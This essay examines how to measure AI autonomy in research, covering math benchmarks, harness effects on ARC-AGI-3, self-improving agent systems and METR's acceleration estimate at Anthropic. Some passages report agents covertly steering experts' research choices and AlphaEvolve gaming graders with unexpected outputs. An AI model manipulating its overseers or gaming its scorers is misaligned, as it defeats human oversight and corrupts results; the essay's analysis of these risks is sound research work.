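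Software could probably do some of the human filtering. A formal proof checker would have caught the flawed arguments if Aletheia could have written its proofs in the required form. But the checker would have accepted the 50 valid but pointless arguments, and it can't check whether a result is new. If Aletheia had continued from its own list of 212, more than half of what it built on would have been wrong.

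### A fixed list and a fixed budget

Most announcements of AI results in mathematics don't include figures like these. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", and introduces a benchmark to address it. Bloom, who runs the website, chose the benchmark's 68 conjectures in advance from 652 problems that were still open. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, so his selection made the test harder. A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

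A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also made many less systematic attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, and it resolved five across all of them.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Counted in the fixed-budget score? |
|---|---|---|
| 74 (disproved) | 6 of 6 | Yes |
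| 126 (proved) | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| 1 (disproved) | 2 of 4 | No |
| 548 (proved) | 1 of 3 | No |
| 571 (proved) | 1 of 3 | No |
| 56 others tried repeatedly | 0 of 172 | No |

The benchmark run resolved two conjectures and cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per conjecture. All the attempts together resolved five and cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per conjecture. An announcement that mentioned only the five proofs would make Astra look more capable and cheaper to use than it was.

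The table also shows a limit of the formula for repeated runs, which assumes that every run has the same chance of success. Astra succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts listed, or 7%, but that average describes none of the conjectures. It solved conjecture 74 every time. Repetition clearly mattered only for conjectures 548 and 571, which a single attempt could easily have missed. For most of the others, two to five attempts made no difference, although many more attempts or a larger budget might have.

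Astra disproved conjecture 1 during the benchmark run, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score, which would otherwise have been three, because the attempt cost $405 and the limit was $300. Astra's prices weren't public at the time, so the software calculated costs using an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Failed attempts that should have ended at $300 cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that the model was shown a larger remaining budget than it really had, which may have changed how it paced its work.

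Lean checks the proofs, so nobody had to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Bloom did similar work in advance by choosing the problems and checking that formal statements matched what Erdős meant. People will also have to judge the proofs' value, because a formal proof can be correct without containing a new idea. Bloom's explanations of the five proofs are placeholders until experts have studied them properly.

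Knowing how many problems a model attempted isn't enough to calculate its success rate if nobody has checked the results. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of results, from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half were unverified at release, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Dividing 722 by 4,000 would therefore give a meaningless success rate, especially since several manuscripts can belong to one family.

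Attempts can also be spread across different systems. In the second round of First Proof, the challenge based on mathematicians' unpublished questions, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and seven problems received at least one passing grade. That result is a useful measure of what the four systems could do collectively when thirty expert referees identified the correct answers, but someone with only one system couldn't count on solving seven.

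### Whether AI can choose the next step

In mathematics a proof checker can replace some human judgement, but most AI research has no equivalent. Anthropic therefore tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation better than the company's researchers. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. In each session it found a point where the researcher took an unhelpful direction. It gave various models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

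Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, won 64%. Both models were tested on moments from the same later sessions.

The 51% figure comes from 129 moments that Anthropic picked because the human choice was weak, so it doesn't mean that Claude matched the researchers. Anthropic says this isn't a like-for-like comparison. It also tested 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

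The overall result depends on how often researchers choose badly. If a fraction *w* of their choices are weak, a model with these two success rates would win

0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

of the time. If a fifth of human choices are weak, that comes to 29%. The model would win more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researchers' choices were weak. This is a rough calculation, because the 20% covers several models and neither set includes ordinary moments when the human choice was merely adequate.

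Hindsight probably distorts both results. In the first set, the judge knew that the researcher's choice had gone badly, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so any flaws in it had not shown up. In the second, the judge knew that the human choice had gone well. The 64% may therefore be too high and the 20% too low. Carrying out both the human's choice and the model's suggestion from the same starting point would be a fairer test, but it would cost much more.

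The comparison between models is better evidence, because every model faced the same moments. With 129 moments, sampling error alone gives a range of about 56% to 72% for the 64% figure and 42% to 60% for the 51% figure. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It also applies only to choosing a branch within an investigation that people had already decided was worth doing.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported where its research staff thought the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the staff credited people with most of these ideas. Researchers in safety and in post-training (the later stages of training, which shape a model's behaviour) credited people with all the main ideas, although AI had helped to carry them out. Some researchers who work on pre-training,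 the first and largest stage, had developed solutions jointly with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. One said that an agent had suggested important ideas.

The Russian report also mentions 101 respondents, but to a different question about what staff would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power. Researchers can evidently value agents highly and still believe that the important ideas are their own.

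People may be poor judges of where an idea came from. If an agent lists thirty possibilities and a researcher picks the one that works, the researcher may remember it as their own idea, and the selection really was theirs. The survey answers also describe models OpenAI had already built, so some of the ideas date from a time when agents were weaker. Still, staff thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pre-training researcher agreed but wasn't at all sure this advantage would last long.

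### When people choose only in name

Researchers who believe they are choosing may be following their agents. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a 2026 Anthropic paper by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, is about how agents influence experts' judgement calls in research. In the trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite from it, people chose the option their agent covertly favoured 86% of the time.

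Pistillo and colleagues report the 86% result in a single sentence, without the number of participants or options. More importantly, they don't report how often people chose the same option when the agent had no hidden preference. If people would have picked the favoured option half the time anyway, the agent changed the outcome in at least 36% of cases. If it was the obvious choice and 80% would have picked it anyway, the agent may have changed the outcome in as few as 6% of cases. The result is a good reason to investigate whether human approval is real, but it doesn't measure how much control people lost.

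An agent can influence a human's choice without lying. It may describe its preferred option in more detail or present it beside two weak alternatives. It may also have read more than the human, in which case agreeing with it is sensible. Pistillo and colleagues note that people who approve proposals tend to ratify what they receive, and that this also happens between human managers and employees.

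They suggest testing approvers with deliberately flawed proposals and recording how many they reject. This would reveal an approver who accepts everything, but the evaluator should also record how many sound proposals the approver rejects, because someone who rejected every proposal would score perfectly on the flawed ones without contributing any judgement. The human selector needs the same two measurements as the AI judge: the share of good proposals accepted and the share of bad proposals accepted.

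An approver who accepts good and bad proposals equally often isn't really selecting, and the research would probably be no worse without the approval step. The company might still describe the work as human-led, and could even use the approver to stay below a warning trigger. Nominal selection of this kind makes a system look less autonomous than it is, while hidden selection among results has the opposite effect.

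### Leaving the choice to the system

An evaluator can test both possibilities by letting the system make the choices. Before the work starts, the evaluator fixes the budget, the materials and the method for judging the final result. The system then decides which ideas to try, how to divide the budget, and when to abandon a branch. At the end, it must name its single best result before anyone tells it which results are good. People can stop a run for safety, but the evaluator reports every such stop and doesn't replace the run with a more convenient one.

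To measure what people would have added, the evaluator gives an expert the same finished results and asks them to choose one, without revealing which one the system chose. A third choice is made at random as a baseline. An independent and more expensive trial then tests which of the chosen results are real.

In the earlier example, each run in a set of forty had a 5% chance of success. A result chosen at random would be good 5% of the time, or about 17% of the time if chosen from the AI judge's accepted list. If the expert chose a good result 60% of the time, people would be contributing a great deal after the run. Even a perfect selector could reach only 87%, because the other 13% of sets would contain no good results. Twenty sets would be enough to reveal a difference as large as 17% versus 60%, or about three good choices versus twelve. If the system chose about as well as the expert,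 the need to choose results would no longer be a reason to think that this kind of research needed people.

The same approach works for choices before and during a run, though it takes more resources. An expert and the system can each choose three ideas from the same list, and agents can then carry out all six with equal budgets. Someone still has to write that list, so this doesn't test whether the system can find a worthwhile question for itself.

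The evaluator should publish every attempt with its cost, including crashes and dead ends. Adamczewski and Bloom come close by reporting results for all 68 conjectures and listing their extra attempts separately. Fixing the budget beforehand matters just as much, because choosing when to stop is also a form of selection. If each run has a 5% chance of success, a team that keeps going until one succeeds will need about twenty runs on average and will always have a success to report.

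## Scaffolding and scoring tools built by people

A system that chooses its own best result within a budget fixed in advance still works entirely inside software that people wrote. This software can determine whether the run succeeds, but it isn't included in a count of interventions because nobody has to touch it during the run.

### What the software does in a long run

A language model on its own only turns one piece of text into another. It can't open a file or start an experiment, and it keeps no memory between calls. Scaffolding, which many developers call a *harness*, turns these separate calls into a continuous piece of work.

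Suppose an agent has two days to make a small language model cheaper to train. The scaffolding gives the agent tools, such as a command line and a file editor. When the agent writes a command, the scaffolding executes it and adds the output to the text the agent reads before its next step. This text eventually becomes too long for the agent to read, so the scaffolding has to shorten it. It might delete the oldest part or replace it with a summary, and it might let the agent keep notes in a file. If the scaffolding deletes the record of a failed experiment, the agent may well run the same experiment again.

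Scaffolding can also divide the work among agents. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) mentions a software engineering system with separate agents for planning, finding the relevant code, editing it and running it. When an attempt fails, the scaffolding may restart it, or make several attempts and have a second model pick the best. It also sends each result to the grader and passes the score back to the agent.

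More scaffolding can make an agent worse. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a coding agent called SICA, which scored about 76% on hard maths and science questions, while the model inside it scored 87% with no scaffolding. The extra steps may have interrupted reasoning that the model does better in one go.

### General software and built-in solutions

Scaffolding such as a command line or a memory file can serve almost any task, but when scaffolding encodes how to solve a particular task, some of the solution comes from the people who built it.

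AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score, uses the same basic loop for every problem, but people can also tailor its setup to a particular one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes what in-house experts learned about one famous problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping. AlphaEvolve did better when the experts asked it for a program that searches for an arrangement of spheres within a time limit, rather than for the arrangement itself, and had it improve the search method and the starting points together. An agent whose scaffolding includes this setup starts with a good deal of mathematical know-how that it didn't have to discover.

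The two kinds can also turn into each other. Google DeepMind put lessons like this one into the instructions of an assistant that helps new users set up their problems, so giving this advice no longer takes an expert's time. A practical way to classify a piece of scaffolding is to check whether it still helps on an unrelated task, as a memory file would and advice about spheres would not.

Software that links every stage of research falls in between. A fixed pipeline from idea to experiment to written paper works for many topics, but people chose its stages. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns against treating an integrated pipeline as scientific autonomy. It rates Sakana AI's AI Scientist, which covers the whole process, at only L2 on a scale from L0 to L4 because people still have to verify its output.

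### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In September 2026 the benchmark's makers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

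| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and, when the history grows too long, replaces it with a summary (*compaction*). The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both run at maximum effort and about 80 points at low effort.

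OpenAI had looked into the cause in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's test of Astra found a larger gap.

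The settings contain no information about any game, and OpenAI uses the same ones in its ordinary products. Astra could therefore already work out the games, and the better harness mostly kept it from losing what it had worked out. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness removes something they have learned to rely on. The 37-point difference doesn't measure the share of the work done by OpenAI's engineers, because neither a model nor a harness can score anything alone.

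For research, the result mainly shows that failure in a poor harness is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. It also shows that comparisons between models are unreliable unless the harness is the same. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

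The result doesn't show that better memory would improve research nearly as much. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and reaching the next level is a signal that the model has understood something correctly. A research agent may get no such signal for days. It is also harder to decide what to keep in a summary of a research project, since a reading that looks like noise on the first day may turn out to be the discovery. Better memory might have helped the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested keep track of their instructions and remaining time, but it seems less likely to have made them abandon a bad idea.

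### Human hours per run

OpenAI's engineers wrote their context management once, and every later run can use it. Whether human-built scaffolding limits the pace of research depends on how often people have to build it again:

human hours per run = *B* / *N* + *h*

Here *B* is the hours people spend building the scaffolding, *N* is the number of runs it serves before they have to rebuild it, and *h* is the hours they spend on each run. If building takes 400 hours and the scaffolding lasts for 1,000 runs, building adds 0.4 hours of human work per run. If people have to rebuild it every 50 runs, it adds 8 hours per run. Five people working a combined 200 hours a week could support 500 runs a week in the first case and 25 in the second, provided the runs themselves needed no attention.

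Runs usually need some human set-up. If each run takes another three hours of it, the weekly totals fall to about 59 and 18. Past a certain point, reusing the scaffolding for more runs hardly helps. Over 100,000 runs, the 400 hours spent building it come to less than 15 seconds per run, but each run still needs three hours of human set-up.

Reported figures for *h* vary. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and reported that preparing a problem took "only up to a few hours" on average. Bäuerle and colleagues found that in-house experts spent many months learning how to phrase problems so that AlphaEvolve could solve them. Adam Zsolt Wagner is an author of both papers, so the difference is probably not a disagreement about the facts. Preparing a problem probably takes a few hours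 for someone who already knows what works, which the in-house experts had spent months learning.

One set-up can also serve several runs. The 11 outside mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study started more than 2,300 experiments in three months, or about 200 each. If someone spends three hours setting up a problem and then runs twenty experiments on it, the set-up takes nine minutes per experiment. But these mathematicians kept revising their goals and scoring rules as they saw results, so they repeated some of the human work with every new experiment.

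### The comparison with laboratory equipment

A biologist gets credit for a discovery even if somebody else built the microscope. By the same argument, scaffolding is equipment, and an agent that uses it to answer a research question has done the research itself. This argument is good for general software such as a command line, which helps an agent roughly as a workbench helps a chemist. It is much weaker for scaffolding that encodes a solution, because a microscope contains no information about what is on the slide.

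Bäuerle and colleagues use the same comparison, but they treat AlphaEvolve itself as the instrument, like an electron microscope, and the mathematician who steers it as the scientist. If they are right, we can learn little from AlphaEvolve's results about research without people, however well equipped that research is.

Even if the agent is the scientist, its software tools need maintenance. A supplier may change how its model accepts requests, a new model may no longer need an old workaround, or a project may need a tool that nobody has written. Human science keeps going because it includes people who build and repair its instruments. Self-sustaining research would need agents that do the same, or it would stop at the first fault its agents couldn't repair.

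### Systems that rewrite their own scaffolding

Several systems now do some of this work. An influential early one, the Darwin Gödel Machine, takes its name from an older theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible to find, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

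The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive. That agent reviews its own failures on a programming benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version and archives it if it can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included a more precise file editor and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing among them.

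The improvements also carried over to a newer model. The system had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its SWE-bench run. When Zhang and colleagues switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. This is some reason to expect a large *N* in the cost formula, at least for general coding tools.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people set the language model, the benchmark and the rule for picking agents from the archive in advance. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) similarly treats the model, the code repositories and the test feedback as outside resources, and the agents' code and the archive as things the system can change. People also wrote the step that guided each agent's search for improvements, and they designed it for programming.

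This last limit affected the system's scores on two other kinds of task. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and on designing rewards to train a simulated robot. With the original instructions, its median score over five runs was 0% on both. Having people rewrite the instructions for each task raised the medians to 59.0% and 34.8%.

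In the new system, agents can also edit the procedure that improves them. The system starts with a command line, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of its code. After 100 rounds, it scored 71.0% on the conference papers and 37.2% on the robot. These scores were at least as high as those of the version that people customised, but with five runs the differences weren't statistically significant. The system also wrote a tracker for its scores and a memory of which changes had worked and why, although nobody had asked for them.

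The gains look somewhat larger than they were. On the conference papers, the first agent scored 0% because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement was learning that format. A third task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems, provides better evidence. Zhang and colleagues froze the improvement procedures that had evolved on the first two tasks and used them to develop new agents over 50 rounds. The new agents reached 62%, compared with 0% for agents produced by the original procedure, so the system had evidently learned something general about building agents.

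A fresh system that could edit everything and had 200 rounds reached 61%, and an experienced one reached 64%, which isn't a significant difference. Experience seems to have saved time without raising the final result much.

People still fixed the model, the tasks, the grader, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which agent to modify next. That rule contains a surprising amount of human judgement. Each agent gets the weight

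1 / (1 + e^(−10*d*)) × 1 / (1 + *c*)

where *d* is its score minus the average of the three best scores, and *c* is the number of working descendants it has already produced. An agent that equals that average and has no descendants gets a weight of 0.50. One that scores ten percentage points higher but has three descendants gets 0.18, so the system picks the weaker, less explored agent almost three times as often. Zhang and colleagues did let the system edit this rule in a preliminary experiment, but they kept the grader out of its reach, partly to stop it from cheating.

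*Meta-Harness* (2026) has no such rule. A coding agent writes new harnesses for a given task. It can read the code, scores and full records of all earlier ones and choose which to build on. The reasoning is that a better coding agent will make better choices, while a rule written by people would not improve. Other methods from 2026 give the system less freedom. *HarnessFlow* (2026) lists one that only searches through settings and another that edits prompts and the software between the model and its tools.

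| System | What it can change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The agent's tools and working procedure | Model, benchmark, selection rule, instructions for finding improvements |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | A program that solves the given problem | Problem statement and grader |
| Hyperagents (2026) | Tools, memory and the improvement procedure | Model, tasks, grader, number of rounds, selection rule |
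| Meta-Harness (2026) | The harness, and which earlier version to build on | The task, and the loop that tests and records each version |

### Human-written graders

AlphaEvolve is in the table because it shows how far a system can get when people give it only a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that it can't modify. It selects some of the better programs so far, has a language model alter them, scores the results and repeats the process thousands of times.

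Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up one important calculation in training the company's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. That implies the calculation took up about 5% of the training time, so removing the rest of it would save only about another 4%. To save more, somebody had to choose another target and write another grader.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company regularly uses the system to design its AI chips. It also reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The human role has changed less. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns calculations on encrypted data, a programmer still starts the workflow by supplying expert instructions, an example program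 and the grader.

AI can draft graders too. Bäuerle and colleagues' assistant writes the starting program and the evaluation function from a plain description, and a second agent looks for known ways to cheat. In internal tests, both the drafts and the users' descriptions were sometimes wrong at first. People checked the set-up with a short trial before starting a full run.

AlphaEvolve sometimes found programs that raised the score without solving the problem, for example by returning an unexpected type of data that the grader scored incorrectly, so people had reason to check its results. This risk makes a grader harder to hand over to an agent than other scaffolding. If an agent writes a bad file editor, its score falls and the system discards the change, but a bad grader may raise the score, and nothing inside the system will reveal the mistake. Keeping the grader fixed is therefore sensible,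 and it doesn't prove that the system couldn't have written a good one. But it means these experiments can't show whether the system would keep working on the intended problem if no person ever looked at the scores.

### Withholding the scaffolding

An evaluator can test whether a system needs human-built scaffolding by removing it and asking the system to build its own. Some tools have to stay, because a model with no tools can't write a file. A fair minimum is a command line, a file editor, an isolated computer, and a description of the answer format.

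The evaluator then compares three versions of the same model on tasks it hasn't seen: with the minimum, with the best human-built scaffolding, and with whatever it built for itself. The share of the human contribution that the system can replace is

(own − minimum) / (human-built − minimum)

The olympiad grading task gives a rough example. The starting agent scored 0%, the fresh hyperagent system reached 61%, and a grading agent designed by people reached 67%. The system therefore achieved 91% of the human-designed agent's improvement over the starting agent. But the starting agent failed only because its answers were in the wrong format. If it would have scored 40% with the right format, the share would be 78%, so the minimum should include the answer format.

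GPT-6 Astra has done something similar on a smaller scale. In another test on ARC-AGI-3, it could run code in a sandbox and built new tools for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat, for predicting where the patrols would go, and for comparing its predictions with what happened. People had built the harness that provided the sandbox, so this wasn't a full test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that also extends its own tools while it works on software problems, and *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) measures how well models can improve an existing harness.

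The human-built grader should be the last tool removed. In a second round, the evaluator gives the system only a goal, such as cheaper training with no loss of quality, and has it write its own scoring program. A hidden grader built by people scores the same results. If both scores rise together, the system could have managed without the human-built grader. If only its own score rises, the system has learned to score well on a bad grader.

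The evaluator can test maintenance by breaking something partway through, for instance by changing the format of a tool's output or swapping in a different model. A system that notices and repairs the fault reduces the human hours in the cost formula, but the repair still takes time and computing power. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks for a single run on SWE-bench. A delay that long would be tolerable once every 1,000 research runs but serious once every 50.

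## Whether autonomous runs add up to self-sustaining research

A research system that repairs its own tools could run for a long time without making progress. Karpathy's agent could test a change to its training script every five minutes and be no better at research after a year. People who expect AI research to sustain itself usually mean more than continuous operation, and they often merge three claims that need different evidence.

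### Three separate claims

Self-sustaining research requires *continuation*, meaning that the research goes on without people, and *self-improvement*, meaning that its output improves the system that does it. It does not require *acceleration*, meaning that each round of research goes faster than the last. A system that made itself slightly better every year, at an ever slower pace, would still be sustaining itself.

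| Example | Continues without people? | Improves the system that does the research? | Each round faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch runs for a year | Yes | No | No |
| An engineer asks an agent to write itself a better file editor | No | Yes | No |
| A laboratory without AI doubles its staff every year | No | No | Yes |
| Agents keep improving their own tools, but each improvement is harder to find | Yes | Yes | No |
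| Anthropic in 2026, by METR's estimate | No | Yes | Probably |

A faster pace of research is poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop. A laboratory that keeps hiring speeds up every year even though its discoveries don't make its researchers any better, and it stops speeding up when the money for salaries runs out. An AI company can speed up in the same way by spending more on chips. At Anthropic, Claude helps build the next Claude and the pace seems to have risen, but people still take part throughout.

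How well research would continue without people is also a matter of degree. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) imagines that the leading AI company fired all its technical staff. She would call AI R&D fully automated if the company's progress on relevant benchmarks slowed by less than 25%, a threshold she admits is arbitrary. A much earlier milestone, *adequacy*, comes when machines can make any progress at all without people. No major sector of the economy has reached it. If every farm worker stopped working, for example, combine harvesters would stand idle and farm output would fall to zero. A company that had just reached adequacy could truthfully say that its research would continue without people, even if it would go at a hundredth of the speed.

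### The cost of the remaining human work

Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up research while people still do part of the work. Suppose people keep 10% of the work and AI does the rest 20 times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now needs 10 days of human work and 4.5 days of AI work, for a total of 14.5 days, which is about 6.9 times faster. Even if the AI were much faster, the project would still need the 10 days of human work, so it could never go more than 10 times faster.

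Human work, which took up a tenth of the old project, takes up 69% of the new one. Doubling the AI's speed again would shorten the project from 14.5 days to about 12.3, making it 18% faster. If agents instead took over half of the human work at their usual speed, the project would take 9.75 days, making it 49% faster. At this stage, the company gains more by giving agents more of the human work than by making them faster.

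Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people, according to a remark by Anthropic that Pistillo and colleagues quote. That waiting looks like a bottleneck of this kind. In a ten-hour session, Claude would work for about two hours. An infinitely fast model would shorten the session to about eight hours, while instant human replies would shorten it to about two.

But people lose very little by leaving a session idle. Someone with five sessions open, each idle 80% of the time, has one agent working on average and may never be short of something to do. A session left open overnight may also count as idle. The figure shows that agents wait for people, but whether this slows the research depends on what the people are doing in the meantime.

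### Why eight times the code means less than eight times the research

AI has increased output most visibly in coding. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) asks what this implies for a researcher's total output, given that coding is only part of the job.

If writing code was half the job, and each experiment needs a fixed amount of code and thought, researchers could run only twice as many experiments even if writing code took no time, because the thinking would take as long as before. A reader commenting on Kwa's post adds that the amount of code wouldn't much more than double either, unless researchers were writing code they didn't need. So an eightfold rise in code means either that much of the extra code is worth little, or that researchers have found ways to use code in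 place of thought. For instance, they might run ten rough experiments instead of carefully planning one.

A common formula in economics allows for this kind of substitution:

research output = *C*ˢ × *T*¹⁻ˢ

Here *C* is the amount of code, *T* is the amount of thinking, and *s* is the share of working time that coding takes. Under this formula, output is highest when people divide their time as before, so *T* stays the same while *C* rises eightfold. Research output then rises by a factor of 8ˢ, which is 2.8 if coding took half of working time, 2 if it took a third and 1.5 if it took a fifth.

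Kwa concludes that the gain from coding agents alone is above 2 in all the models he considered. He presents this as his own opinion, says that others at METR disagree, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. He also assumes that lines of code are as good and as concise as they were before 2025. If half of the new lines were padding, useful code would have risen only fourfold, and the gain would fall from 2.8 to 2 for someone who used to spend half their time coding.

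Another commenter says their product development team can now test more ideas at lower cost, but finds good ones about as often as before. If AI research works the same way, more code leads to more experiments but not many more discoveries.

The gain in the whole field's progress is smaller still than the gain in each researcher's output, because research also needs computing power. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling research labour makes progress at most 1.4 times faster. Eight times the code, twice the research per person and 1.4 times the progress could therefore all be true at once.

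### When each round speeds up the next

The arithmetic so far covers a single step, in which AI improves and research speeds up once. Research keeps accelerating only if that step repeats, which depends on how much harder each new improvement is to find.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Each round lasts until the total amount of research ever done has doubled. The result is a more efficient AI, which gets more research out of the same computers. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles once. Each round contains twice as much research as the one before, and the AI does it 2ʳ times as fast. Each round therefore takes

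2¹⁻ʳ

times as long as the previous one. If the first round takes 12 months, the next three go as follows.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research (*r*) | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, meaning that doubling the research input yields more than one doubling of efficiency. When *r* is below 1, the system can still improve itself indefinitely without people, but ever more slowly. If *r* stayed at 1.5, each round would be so much shorter than the last that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. That can't happen, so *r* would have to fall eventually as ideas or something else ran short.

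*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., September 2026) finds that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to make AI research self-sustaining.

Keeping people in the process weakens the loop. If doubling the AI's efficiency raises the total pace of research by only *k* doublings, progress accelerates only when *r* × *k* is above 1. In the project where people keep 10% of the work, raising the AI's speed from 20 to 40 times human speed makes the whole project 18% faster, which is about a quarter of a doubling, so *r* would have to be above 4. When the AI was only twice as fast as people, doubling its speed would have raised the pace by 69%, and an *r* of about 1.3 would have been enough. As long as people keep a fixed share of the work, the loop gets weaker as the AI gets faster. Removing them could make progress accelerate where it had been slowing, even if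 the AI itself did not improve.

Scarce computing power can weaken the loop in the same way. If experiments have to wait for processors, a more efficient researcher lengthens the queue without speeding up the research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether this is happening comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held around fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

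The assessment covered models the public had never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 onwards as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

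The estimate depends a good deal on what goes into it.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR. |
| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
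| The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the drop to 1.4 among the assessment's important limitations. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The last row comes from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), which reports METR's explanation that its figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models.

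METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Compute was still growing, but its growth hadn't sped up in a way that could explain the results. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation that the laboratory just kept buying more compute.

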